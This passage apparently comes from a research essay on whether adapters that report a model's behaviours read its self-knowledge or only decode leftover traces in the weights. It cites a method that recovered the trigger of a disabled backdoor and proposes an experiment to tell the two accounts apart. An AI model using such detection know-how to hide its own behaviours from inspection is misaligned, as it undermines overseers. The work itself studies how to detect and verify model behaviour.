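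*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies even without such adapters, and that this access emerges from standard training. Even if that is right, an adapter trained on hundreds of labelled examples could still produce its reports without using that access.

Researchers could distinguish knowledge from decoding more directly by separating the behaviour from its traces. Khilar's method for reading weights returned the trigger of a backdoor that had stopped working, as expected of a method that reads traces. Researchers could disable a behaviour with a small change late in the network, leave the earlier traces in place, and query the adapter again. If it still reported the behaviour, it would be decoding the traces. If it stopped reporting that behaviour but still reported others accurately, it would be using something closer to what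 the model actually does. Singh and colleagues would still want evidence from inside the network that the model represents its own state, because a simple detector connected to the behaviour could give the same answers.
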